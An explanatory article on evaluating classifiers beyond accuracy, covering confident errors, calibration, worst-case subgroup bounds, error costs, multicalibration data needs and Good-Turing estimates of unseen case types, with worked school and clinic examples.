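# Evaluating predictive models beyond accuracy: how a high average can hide risky cases

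## What accuracy counts and what it leaves out

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a description of a case and returns a guess about something the user does not yet know, such as whether a student will pass a course or whether a web page contains hate speech. Developers usually build one by machine learning, which means fitting the program to past cases whose answers they already have. Before fitting, they set aside some of those cases as a held-out test set, and afterwards they compare the model's predictions on them with the true answers. Unseen cases are cases that nobody used to build the model. They include the test set and all the cases people later use the model on.

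Testing a predictive model usually produces a single number, its accuracy, which is the share of tested cases it predicted correctly. Evaluating the model beyond accuracy means asking what kinds of cases it got wrong and whether its output contained any sign that those predictions might be wrong.

*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, a paper on how to score classifiers (models that sort cases into classes), defines accuracy as the probability P(c(x) = y) that classifier c gives the right label y to a case x drawn at random from some distribution D. A test set gives an estimate of that probability if its cases also come from D. Relying on the estimate in practice assumes that the cases in use come from D as well. If they don't, the estimate may be badly off. Researchers call this difference between the two distributions distribution shift.

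The best-known problem with accuracy arises when one class is rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) puts the share of web pages containing hate speech at far less than 0.1%. A filter that passes every page would therefore be more than 99.9% accurate but useless, because it would catch no hate speech. Balanced accuracy fixes this particular problem by averaging the accuracy within each class. The filter gets 100% on harmless pages and 0% on hate speech, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

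### Confident errors and unsure cases

Most classifiers produce a confidence along with each label. This is the probability, or a score derived from it, that the model assigns to its own prediction. The probability can be taken at face value only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the actual rate of correct predictions. People act on this confidence. An evaluator picks a threshold and treats predictions above it as confident and the rest as unsure.

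*Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) defines confidence for models that predict whether a student will fail a course. The model outputs a probability of failure p, and a p of 0.5 or more counts as a predicted failure. Confidence is the distance of p from 0.5, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5. The paper sets the threshold at 0.25, which means that a prediction counts as confident when the model gives it a probability of at least 75%. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018) uses a much higher threshold in a measure called E99, the error rate among predictions with at least 99% confidence.

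No confidence threshold is inherently correct. Raising the threshold turns some confident errors into unsure cases without changing any predictions, so a count of confident errors means little without the threshold.

Predictions can be sorted by confidence and correctness into three categories. A confident and correct prediction is called a "known known", a confident and wrong one is an "unknown unknown" (here called a confident error), and an unsure one is a "known unknown". The names come from outside machine learning. Smithson (2019), in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, traces the two-by-two table of knowns and unknowns to a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin, and Attenberg and colleagues opened their paper with former US defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld's remark about things "we don't know we don't know". Machine learning researchers used the division before they used these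 names. *Experimental Comparison of Classification Uncertainty for Randomised and Bayesian Decision Tree Ensembles*, from 2005, has many classifiers vote on each case and sorts the outcomes into confidently correct, confidently incorrect and uncertain. If 998 of 1,000 classifiers agree, the confidence is 0.998, and if they agree on the wrong class, the result is a confident error.

Authors disagree on whether a correct but low-confidence prediction is a known unknown. Galici and colleagues count every low-confidence case as one, right or wrong. Bansal and Weld, in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, also apply the term to inputs on which the classifier has low confidence. In other work on the same problem, the term covers only low-confidence cases that the model gets wrong. Attenberg and colleagues describe known unknowns in one passage as the cases the model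 is uncertain about and in another as its "small mistakes".

Part of the confusion is that Kerwin's table has four cells and the machine learning version usually has three. Galici and colleagues explain that in "unknown unknown" the second word refers to whether the model has the right label, and the first to whether its confidence reflects that. On this reading, an unsure but correct prediction ought to be an "unknown known", a term hardly anyone wants to use. The broad definition has a practical advantage because a user can identify all the unsure cases at the moment of prediction, but needs the true answers to identify the wrong ones. From here on, "unsure case" therefore means any case below the threshold, with "wrong" added where it matters.

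### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same 1,000 unseen cases, with the same threshold. Model A has high confidence on 700 cases and gets 14 of them wrong; it has low confidence on the other 300 and gets 86 of those wrong. Model B has high confidence on 950 cases and gets 80 of them wrong; it has low confidence on the other 50 and gets 20 of those wrong.

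| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 686 | 870 |
| Confident and wrong | 14 | 80 |
| Unsure and correct | 214 | 30 |
| Unsure and wrong | 86 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Both models make 100 errors, so both have 90% accuracy, because accuracy does not depend on how confident the predictions were. Balanced accuracy is also 90% for both if the two classes are the same size and each model's errors are split evenly between them.

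A school or hospital might act directly on the confident predictions and pass the unsure ones to a member of staff. Even if that person gets every one right, 14 errors get through with Model A and 80 with Model B, although both models are 90% accurate.

Model A's advantage requires more staff work, since it sends 300 cases for review and Model B sends 50. The 250 extra reviews prevent 66 errors, or about one for every four reviews, which is well worth the effort in a cancer clinic but probably a waste of money for film recommendations. The advantage matters when people use confidence to decide what to check. If the institution ignores confidence and acts on every prediction, the two models lead to the same number of errors.

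A "rate of confident errors" can be a share of all cases, of confident predictions or of all errors. Model B's 80 confident errors are 8% of its cases, 8.4% of its confident predictions and 80% of its errors. For Model A, the figures are 1.4%, 2% and 14%. Galici and colleagues report confident errors as a share of all students, while *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* reports them as a share of confident predictions, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

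A combined score can also mislead. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) separates predictions into four groups, according to whether they are accurate or inaccurate and certain or uncertain, and derives several measures from them. The probability that a certain prediction is accurate is 98% for Model A and 91.6% for Model B. The probability that an inaccurate prediction is uncertain is 86% for Model A and 20% for Model B. Both measures favour Model A. A third measure, the share of all predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain, favours Model B, by 89% to 77.2%. The order changes because this measure counts Model A's 214 uncertain but correct predictions as failures. Someone worried about confident errors would choose the wrong model if they relied on it.

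### Two meanings of coverage

Two groups of researchers use "coverage" to mean different things. In work on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer, it means the fraction of cases the model does answer, or more plainly, the answered share. If Models A and B declined all their unsure cases, their coverage in this sense would be 70% and 95%.

Coverage, in the sense kept from here on, is the share of cases expected in use that resemble cases in the available sample. It depends on the data and on the world, and no setting of the threshold changes it. Imagine a school that builds a model on records of its own pupils and lends it to a neighbouring school, where a fifth of the pupils come from a kind of background that appears nowhere in those records. Coverage is at most 80%. The answered share may still be 100%, since nothing stops the model from returning a prediction, perhaps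 a confident one, for every pupil. (Bansal and Weld have a further use of the word, for how well a set of discovered errors represents the queries a model can expect.)

### From comparing algorithms to hunting for errors

In the 1990s, researchers mostly wanted to know which learning algorithm was better, and they judged this by comparing accuracies on standard data sets. Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) criticized the practice in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. After testing standard algorithms on benchmark data, they reported "serious concerns" about such comparisons and doubted the conclusions drawn from them. They recommended the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead, which plots the share of positive cases a model catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags as the cutoff for flagging changes.

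The defence of accuracy rested largely on convenience, which is a reasonable argument. *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*, a blog summary of a discussion with Provost, points out that two ROC curves don't always show which of two algorithms is better, while accuracy summarises each algorithm in a single number. SVDS's *The Basics of Classifier Evaluation* (2015) still advised against accuracy because classes can be imbalanced, some errors are more serious than others, and conditions change.

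None of those grounds concerns confidence, and the ROC curve does not capture confident errors because it depends only on the order in which a model ranks the cases. If we moved all of Model A's probabilities closer to 0 or 1 without changing their order, hundreds of uncertain predictions would become confident, including wrong ones, but the curve would stay the same.

In 2011, Attenberg and colleagues, again including Provost, studied confident errors at a firm that filters web pages so that advertisements do not appear next to hate speech. They noted that such a firm may never learn of its worst mistakes. A card company hears from the customer when it misses a fraud, but a hateful page that the filter passes as harmless usually goes unreported.

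Checking a random sample is an impractical way to find rare errors. Suppose a filter is 95% accurate on each class, and one page in a thousand contains hate speech. Among 20,000 pages, about 20 contain hate speech, and the filter misses one. To find that page, staff must read all 20,000, and they will also find about 1,000 false alarms. The standard shortcut was to have people label the cases on which the model is least certain. For this purpose it is worse than useless, because such strategies "look exactly where we don't want to look". The paper instead proposed paying people to look for confident errors. A journal version followed in 2015, and the NYU Center for Data Science described its aim as finding the blind spots in machine learning techniques, which are regions of similar cases where a model errs systematically.

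### What researchers report

These criticisms were well known by the time Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) surveyed evaluation methods in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*. They sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging between 2017 and 2021, of which 195 evaluated a machine learning model. Accuracy or error rate was the most common type of measure, used in 76 papers. In 175 papers, the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 included any test on data from a different distribution. Only 31 reported statistical significance, and 26 gave error bars. Few papers analysed the errors themselves or broke results down by type of case.

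They also list six assumptions a reader must accept to treat accuracy as a measure of fitness for use. Four bear directly on hidden risk. The first is that a model can be judged by its predicted label alone, without its confidence. The second is that the inputs can be ignored once the prediction is made, which makes it impossible to see which cases fail. The third is that all failures are equal, so labelling a photographed person as an animal counts no more than a harmless mix-up. The fourth is that the test data represent the cases the model will meet in use.

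Hutchinson and colleagues grant that measuring accuracy on data from the same distribution as the training data makes sense if the goal is to learn whether an algorithm generalizes. Problems arise when people evaluate a model the same way to decide whether to deploy it.

More recent counts cover narrower fields, but they show little sign that practice has changed much. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Buggy parts are almost always the minority, which makes a model's accuracy look better than its ability to find them. Even so, 38 of the 97 studies of classifiers (39%) used accuracy, the same share as in the 2022 survey, though the typical study used three measures and studies seldom relied on accuracy alone. Only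 32 of 83 relevant studies showed how much their results varied, and 24 of the 101 papers did not test their models on unseen cases. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reports of results in studies of AI hiring tools were single figures with no measure of variability.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 101,900 published benchmark results for 5,816 AI models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Where more than one organization had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

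Neither the 2022 survey nor the defect-prediction audit has a separate category for confident errors, so how often researchers report them remains unclear. Readers cannot count these errors themselves, because rebuilding the table for Models A and B takes every individual prediction and its confidence. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) names lack of access to results, along with aggregate metrics, as a limit on understanding. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) may lead to a broader count. It sets out a protocol for auditing articles from 2022 to 2025 across fields, but the audit has not yet been done.

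## Theory: how a high average can contain concentrated errors

Accuracy is a good basis for choosing a model when every error does the same amount of harm and the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will be used on.

Random sampling makes the test result trustworthy because the mean of a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the population mean. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking models after release, repeats this standard fact. The estimate is also fairly precise. If a model gets 90% of 1,000 sampled cases right, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points.

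If every error does the same harm, the expected harm per case is the error rate times the harm per error, so the more accurate of two models is expected to do less harm. Someone who acts on every prediction and cares only about total harm can therefore choose between them on accuracy alone. But most people also care about something other than total harm, and the other conditions often fail too.

### The lowest accuracy a subgroup can have

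Even when both conditions hold, accuracy does not show where the errors fall. Suppose an evaluator divides the test cases into k subgroups that do not overlap. Overall accuracy A is the mean of the subgroup accuracies, with each one weighted by the subgroup's share of the cases:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₖAₖ

Now take a single subgroup with share w and accuracy a, and let b be the accuracy on all the other cases. Then A = wa + (1 − w)b. For a given A, the subgroup does worst when the model gets every other case right, so that b = 1. Solving for a gives 1 − (1 − A)/w, and since accuracy can't be negative, the result is

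lowest possible subgroup accuracy = max(0, 1 − (1 − A)/w)

A model with 95% overall accuracy could misclassify every member of a subgroup that makes up 5% of cases, or half the members of a subgroup that makes up 10%.

| Subgroup's share of cases | Lowest accuracy if overall is 90% | If overall is 95% | If overall is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
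| 20% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% | 98% |

High overall accuracy therefore limits the error rate in large subgroups, but only weakly in small ones. A model that is 99% accurate can be wrong on every case in a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data.

In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove the same result in terms of errors: the error rate on the worst-off fraction α of cases is the overall error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. They conclude that, because this worst-case figure depends only on the average, searching for the classifier with the best worst case leads to the one with the best average, which ordinary training already aims for.

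Choosing between models at random can spread errors more evenly across cases. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and no two get the same case wrong. If the user picks one of the five at random for each prediction, no case has more than a 20% chance of an error. Compared with using a single model, the error rate on the worst-off 10% of cases falls from 100% to 20%. Expected accuracy stays at 90%, but which cases the model gets wrong now depends partly on chance.

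The worst-off 10% in this argument may share nothing except that the model got them wrong. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers a narrower and more useful worst case. The evaluator picks some attributes, such as age, race or text length, and estimates the expected error for each combination of their values. The evaluator then takes the combinations with the highest expected error until they make up a share α of the population. The average error across them is the worst for any subgroup of at least that size that the attributes can define.

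An evaluator can also work backwards from the highest acceptable error rate to find the smallest share of cases at which every subgroup of that size or larger stays within it. The simple bound gives a rough answer. If a model is 95% accurate and an error rate of 20% is acceptable, every subgroup with at least a quarter of the cases stays within that limit, however it is defined, because 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. A guarantee for smaller subgroups requires data on their attributes.

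Li and colleagues search over all subgroups at once because the vulnerable ones are hard to identify in advance. Their example is a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied significantly across combinations of age and race, so an evaluator who checked age and race separately could have missed the patients whose doses it predicted least accurately.

### When the cases in use are different

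If the tested cases are not a random sample of those in use, the weighted mean can differ between testing and use, because the subgroups' shares or the model's accuracy within a subgroup may differ.

A model that gets half the cases right in a subgroup making up 10% of the data, and every other case right, has an accuracy of 95%. If the subgroup grows to 40% of the cases in use, accuracy drops to 80%, although the model is just as good at each kind of case. An evaluator could have calculated this drop beforehand from the accuracy in each group, but not from the overall figure alone.

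Subgroup figures don't help when accuracy within the subgroup changes. Mansouri (2026) demonstrated this in *Fisher-Glass Learning* with Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds cut out of photographs onto scenes of land or water. The model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Across five training runs, it was 92.0% accurate on waterbirds with water backgrounds. Mansouri then moved the same birds onto new backgrounds, leaving the correct labels unchanged. Accuracy was 93.2% when the new background was also water, so replacing the background did not in itself reduce accuracy. When the new background was land, accuracy fell to 40.6%.

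Mansouri's procedure for choosing a subgroup to test considered only subgroups with at least average accuracy, so an evaluator looking for weak spots in a table of subgroup results would have had no reason to worry about the one chosen.

### Rare classes and unequal costs

When there are two classes, a table called a confusion matrix counts each kind of error separately. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives one for ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test included 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours, and counted a woman as high risk if the model put her probability at 10% or more. The first two columns of numbers below come from that paper. The other two are for an imagined clinic with 1,000 patients, only 20 of whom have malignant tumours,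 assuming the model catches the same proportion of malignant tumours and raises false alarms for the same proportion of benign ones.

| | Study: malignant | Study: benign | Clinic: malignant | Clinic: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 | 19 | 349 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 | 1 | 631 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags. In the study, precision was 414/578, or 72%, and recall was 414/434, or 95%. Accuracy was 79%. In the clinic, recall is still 95%, but precision is only 5%, because false alarms from the many benign tumours far outnumber the few malignant ones. Accuracy is 65%. A rule that flags nobody would be 98% accurate there but have a recall of zero.

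Whether the clinic should prefer the model to that rule depends on what each kind of error costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, use a formula in which π is the share of positive cases, a false alarm costs c and a missed positive case costs 1 − c:

expected cost = c × (1 − π) × (share of negatives flagged) + (1 − c) × π × (share of positives missed)

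When c is one half, the expected cost is half the error rate, so accuracy equals 1 − 2 × expected cost. Choosing the most accurate model therefore means treating a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

According to Van Calster and colleagues, the 10% cutoff implies that missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as unnecessary advanced surgery. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 9, the model's total harm is 349 + 9 = 358, while the total for flagging nobody is 20 × 9 = 180. At this ratio, flagging nobody is both the most accurate option and the least harmful. But clinicians from different countries gave a range of acceptable cutoffs, and the lowest, 5%, implies a ratio of 19 to 1. At that ratio the model is slightly better, with a total of 368 against 380 for flagging nobody. The two options break even at a ratio of about 18. In the study itself, where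 nearly half the tumours were malignant, the model is far better even at nine to one, with a total of 344 against 3,906 for flagging nobody.

Accuracy cannot reflect any of this because it does not include the costs of errors. Flores and colleagues conclude that accuracy is meaningful only when those costs are balanced, the share of positive cases is stable and people agree on the trade-offs, conditions that are rarely met in practice. Yet accuracy remains popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of them, accuracy was the most common measure for two-class models, appearing in more than half the papers. At the third, a conference on health, researchers preferred the area under the ROC curve.

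### How many confident errors to expect

Besides the consequences of errors, a model's confidence is a reason to look beyond its predicted labels. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) formally defines a model as calibrated if, among all cases to which it assigns a probability v, the outcome occurs in a proportion v. For a model's confidence in its own predictions, this means that 92% of the predictions made with 92% confidence are correct. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds the actual rate of correct predictions.

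Improving a model's calibration can lower its accuracy. ADNEX underestimated risk in the study, where 23% more women had malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities, recall at the 10% cutoff rose, but precision and accuracy fell. Correct probabilities reliably lead to higher accuracy only when the cutoff is 50%, which few medical decisions call for.

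Calibration also makes it possible to work out how many confident errors a model should make. If a calibrated model has 92% confidence in a prediction, the chance of an error is 8%. Adding up these chances over all the confident predictions gives the expected number of errors:

expected confident errors = sum of (1 − confidence)

The actual number will vary around this. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes the variation with the Poisson binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total when independent events have different chances of happening.

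Model B, from the earlier example, made 950 confident predictions and got 80 of them wrong. If its average confidence was 0.92, the expected number of errors is 950 × 0.08 = 76, with a standard deviation of at most 8.4, so 80 errors is unremarkable. If the average was 0.99, the expected number is 9.5, with a standard deviation of about 3. Model B then made about 70 more errors than expected, which chance can't plausibly explain.

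In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) objected to earlier work on confident errors. For two-class problems, researchers typically count an error as confident if the model's confidence was above 0.65. A perfectly calibrated model gets 35% of its predictions wrong at that level of confidence, so someone who looks for confident errors will find plenty and may learn only that the model errs as often as its confidence implies. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, a 2020 follow-up, adds that a search that finds errors at the expected rate reveals no more about a model's weaknesses than random sampling would.

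Maurer and Bennette propose dividing the number of errors found by the number expected, and they use this ratio to compare search methods in an experiment. They adapted it from a ratio medical statisticians use to compare the number of deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risks. For Model B, the ratio is about 1.05 if average confidence is 0.92 and 8.4 if it is 0.99.

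The ratio can reverse a comparison based on raw counts. Model A made 14 errors in 700 confident predictions. If its average confidence was 0.98, it made as many errors as expected. But if its average confidence was 0.999, the expected number was 0.7, and it made 20 times as many. Model A would then be more overconfident than a Model B with average confidence of 0.92, despite making far fewer confident errors.

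The objection is correct, but an expected error does as much harm as an unexpected one. If a school treats every prediction above the threshold as safe, it will accept about 76 wrong predictions from Model B, even if the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Maurer and Bennette similarly argue in their introduction that confident errors are harmful because people take few precautions against them.

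If a model makes more errors than its confidence implies, its probabilities are wrong and need correcting. If the errors are expected but too numerous, the school should raise its confidence threshold. When confidence is calibrated, the school can set the threshold by reviewing a prediction whenever (1 − confidence) × (cost of an error) exceeds the cost of the review. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, staff should check every prediction with less than 95% confidence, which would include many of Model B's supposedly safe ones.

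The sum of (1 − confidence) can also be computed without the true answers, so developers can use it to estimate a model's accuracy in use before the outcomes are known. But it underestimates errors when the model is overconfident, which is when a warning would be most useful. If Model B's average confidence were 0.99, the sum would give about 10 confident errors instead of 80. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) attributes over-optimistic estimates to this problem and argues that existing methods of this kind perform poorly when some classes are much rarer than others, as is common in medical imaging. It proposes adjusting the model's confidence separately for each class.

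### Calibration is also an average

Adjusting by class helps because a model can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for some cases. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) calls calibration "an average notion". Gopalan and Hu give the example of a model that predicts disease. Its probabilities may be right for the whole population but wrong for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much.

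Suppose Model B gives all 950 of its confident predictions a confidence of 0.92, and 95 of them concern pupils who recently changed schools. The 80 errors might be divided like this:

| | Predictions | Expected errors | Actual errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed schools | 95 | 7.6 | 40 | 57.9% |
| All others | 855 | 68.4 | 40 | 95.3% |
| Total | 950 | 76 | 80 | 91.6% |

The model is overconfident by 34 percentage points for the pupils who changed schools and slightly underconfident for everyone else. These errors nearly cancel, so the model looks almost perfectly calibrated overall. The subgroup bound also applies to calibration, with confidence in place of overall accuracy. Among predictions made with 92% confidence, a calibrated model could be wrong about every member of a subgroup that makes up 8% of those predictions.

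Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, introduces more averaging. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts predictions into bands of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps. Opposite errors within a band cancel out. If half the predictions in a band have 85% confidence and are right 95% of the time, while the other half have 95% confidence and are right 85% of the time, the band's gap is zero even though every prediction's confidence is off by ten points. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, cite a proof that, sampling noise aside, banding can understate the true calibration error but never overstate it.

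At the other extreme, an evaluator could demand calibration for every possible combination of inputs, but Van Calster and colleagues consider that unachievable in practice. Multicalibration, a compromise that computer scientists introduced in 2018, requires the model to be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap.

This would improve Model B. If the collection included pupils who changed schools, the model's confidence in those 95 predictions would have to fall to about 58%. With a threshold of 75%, for example, they would become unsure cases, and a member of staff would review them. These 95 extra reviews would reduce the number of confident errors from 80 to 40, while the predicted labels and accuracy would stay the same.

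Multicalibration can require much more data than ordinary calibration. Let ε be the largest calibration error the developer will accept. Ordinary calibration takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. That is enough to estimate the average probability, and a model that gives everyone this average is calibrated, though useless for telling cases apart. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration takes on the order of 1/ε³ cases for the hardest possible data, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 cases for ordinary calibration and a million for multicalibration.

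The proof rules out the lazy solution by constructing a surprisingly small set of groups. Any model calibrated on all of them must come close to the true probability for every kind of case, and learning those probabilities takes more data.

If the list of groups is fixed, the requirement returns to the order of 1/ε². The developer can split the population by which groups each person belongs to and predict the average outcome in each part. But ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 parts, and each needs enough cases for a reliable average. A school can probably get calibrated predictions for a handful of known groups this way, but protecting groups nobody has thought of is much harder.

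Small groups can still have large calibration gaps, because the error in these theorems is the gap within a group multiplied by the group's share of the population. An error of 0.01 therefore permits a gap of up to 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 2% of cases. To limit that gap to five points, a developer has to aim for an error of 0.001, which takes a thousand times as much data under the 1/ε³ rule.

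A more accurate model does not always fix errors concentrated in subgroups. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) uses simulated data with subgroups that stand for gender and ethnicity. It points out that flexible models such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, often have a lower average error than a simple linear model without having less bias within subgroups.

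## Theory: estimating how many future cases are unlike any in the sample

An evaluator can check a subgroup only if the sample contains some of its members. But every finite sample lacks some kinds of case, and the model may be used on them. Statisticians call the total probability of these absent kinds the missing mass. Coverage is the remaining probability, so a missing mass of 4% means coverage of 96%.

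We can estimate the missing mass from the kinds of case that appeared only once in the sample. The sample proportions don't give it directly, because a kind that never appeared has a share of zero.

### The Good-Turing estimate

To estimate the missing mass, an evaluator sorts the n cases in the sample into types, counts the types with exactly one case, and divides by n:

estimated missing mass = (number of types that appear exactly once) / n

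Suppose a school trains a model on the records of 1,000 pupils, and 40 of them are each the only pupil of their type. The estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%, so about one in 25 future pupils should belong to a type that isn't in the records.

I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War (Painsky, 2022, *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*). Good published it in 1953.

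We can see why the estimate works by removing one pupil from the 1,000 records and treating that pupil as a new arrival. The pupil's type is missing from the other 999 records only if no other pupil belonged to it. Repeating this for every pupil gives 1,000 simulated arrivals, 40 of which have a type not found in the other 999 records. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) derives the Good-Turing estimate from this leave-one-out procedure and applies the same idea to other quantities that depend on the sample.

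The procedure measures how often a case is unlike any of 999 others, but the school wants to know how often a new case will be unlike any of its 1,000. If a type has probability p, the chance that the first n cases all miss it and the next case belongs to it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Summing this over all types gives the expected missing mass. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that this sum equals the expected number of types appearing once in a sample of n + 1 cases, divided by n + 1. Using n cases instead makes the estimate too high on average, by at most 2/(n + 1), which is 0.2 percentage points for the school.

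Chance is a bigger problem. The worst-case error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. In a very small sample, a single case can change the estimate a lot. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which appear only once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/15, or 20%. If four meanings had appeared once, the estimate would be 27%, and if only two had, it would be 13%. The paper proposes a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50% when the evidence for it is fragile, but on simulated data the correction estimated missing mass only about as well as the original formula.

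### What the missing mass adds to accuracy

Treating seen and unseen types as two subgroups, with M for the missing mass, gives the same kind of weighted mean as before:

overall error = (1 − M) × (error on seen types) + M × (error on unseen types)

Suppose the school's model is wrong for 5% of pupils whose type appears in the training records and 50% of pupils whose type doesn't. If M is 4%, the overall error is 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 50%, or 6.8%.

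Accuracy measured on a random test sample already includes these extra errors. Among 1,000 new pupils, about 40 would belong to unseen types, and the model would get 20 of them wrong, along with 48 of the other 960. The test would correctly give an accuracy of 93.2%, but that figure alone would not show that the 4% of pupils from unseen types account for 29% of the errors, or that the model is ten times as likely to be wrong about them.

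Because its test set is random, the school can check which test pupils belong to types absent from the training records and calculate their error rate without using Good-Turing. With only 40 such pupils, though, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Good-Turing is most useful when there is no second sample, or for estimating the share of future pupils whose types are missing from both the training and test data.

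If the test sample isn't random, the average may be wrong. If the developers threw out test pupils who didn't fit any type in the training records, they would measure an error rate of 5% instead of 6.8%. At the neighbouring school from the earlier example, a fifth of pupils come from a background absent from the records. The same error rates for pupils who fit a known type and pupils who don't would give an overall error of 14% there.

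The 50% in this calculation can't come from Good-Turing, because how badly a model does on unseen types depends on whether the patterns it learned elsewhere still hold. A model that predicts exam results from coursework marks may do well on a pupil from a village that was not in its training data.

Birthdays are the opposite case, because nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this to explain some of the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model (one that has had only its initial training on text) to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The error rate is then at least as large as the missing mass, unless the model declines to answer.

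For one kind of model, an evaluator can estimate the error rate from the training data alone. Feldman and colleagues consider an ordinary classifier with a list of exceptions, which holds the right answer for every training case the classifier got wrong. The combined model's training accuracy is always 100%, which is no help in estimating its error rate on new cases. It fails on a new case only if the classifier is wrong and the case did not appear in training. The evaluator can therefore estimate the error rate as the share of training cases that the classifier got wrong and that appeared only once. If there are 25 such cases among 1,000, the estimate is 2.5%.

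The estimate can fail because the same data determine both where the classifier errs and how many of those cases appeared once. Feldman and colleagues construct an example of this failure, but also prove that the estimate is reliable if the classifier comes from a simple enough family.

### Types with too few cases

One earlier case is often too little to learn from. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore choose a minimum number of cases τ and add up the probabilities P(x) of all types x that fall short of it:

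B(τ) = sum of P(x) over all types x with fewer than τ cases in the sample

When τ is 1, this is the missing mass. The word "blind" is a little misleading, since it applies to any type with scarce data, even one the model predicts perfectly. A weighted version multiplies each probability by a number for the harm an error would do, so that a wearable sensor's data on falls can count for more than its data on walking.

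Pal and colleagues split accuracy in the same way, with a weight of B for blind types and 1 − B for supported types (those with at least τ cases). They call this a "coverage-imposed" ceiling on accuracy. But the equation holds for any division of the cases into two groups, such as pupils born on odd dates and pupils born on even dates, so it limits accuracy only if the model is known to do badly on the blind types. If B is 95% and nothing else is known, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

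One of their experiments uses 1,533 five-second windows from two people in PAMAP2, a public collection of body-sensor recordings of everyday activities. Sorting the windows by activity gives 14 types. Adding chest-sensor tilt gives 44, and adding movement intensity as well gives 78. The average number of windows per type falls from 110 to 20, and blind-spot mass rises accordingly.

Their main result is that blind-spot mass reaches about 95% at τ = 5 in two unrelated settings: their own sensor data, sorted into even finer categories, and 275 hospital admissions, sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. The hospital figure, 94.9%, means only 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that appeared at least five times.

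Pal and colleagues take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of machine learning systems. This conclusion seems far too strong. They chose how to sort cases into types in both settings, and a coarser sorting would have given a lower figure in either one. They also report accuracy by activity and sensor position, but not separately for supported and blind types, so the experiments don't show that the models did worse where data were scarce.

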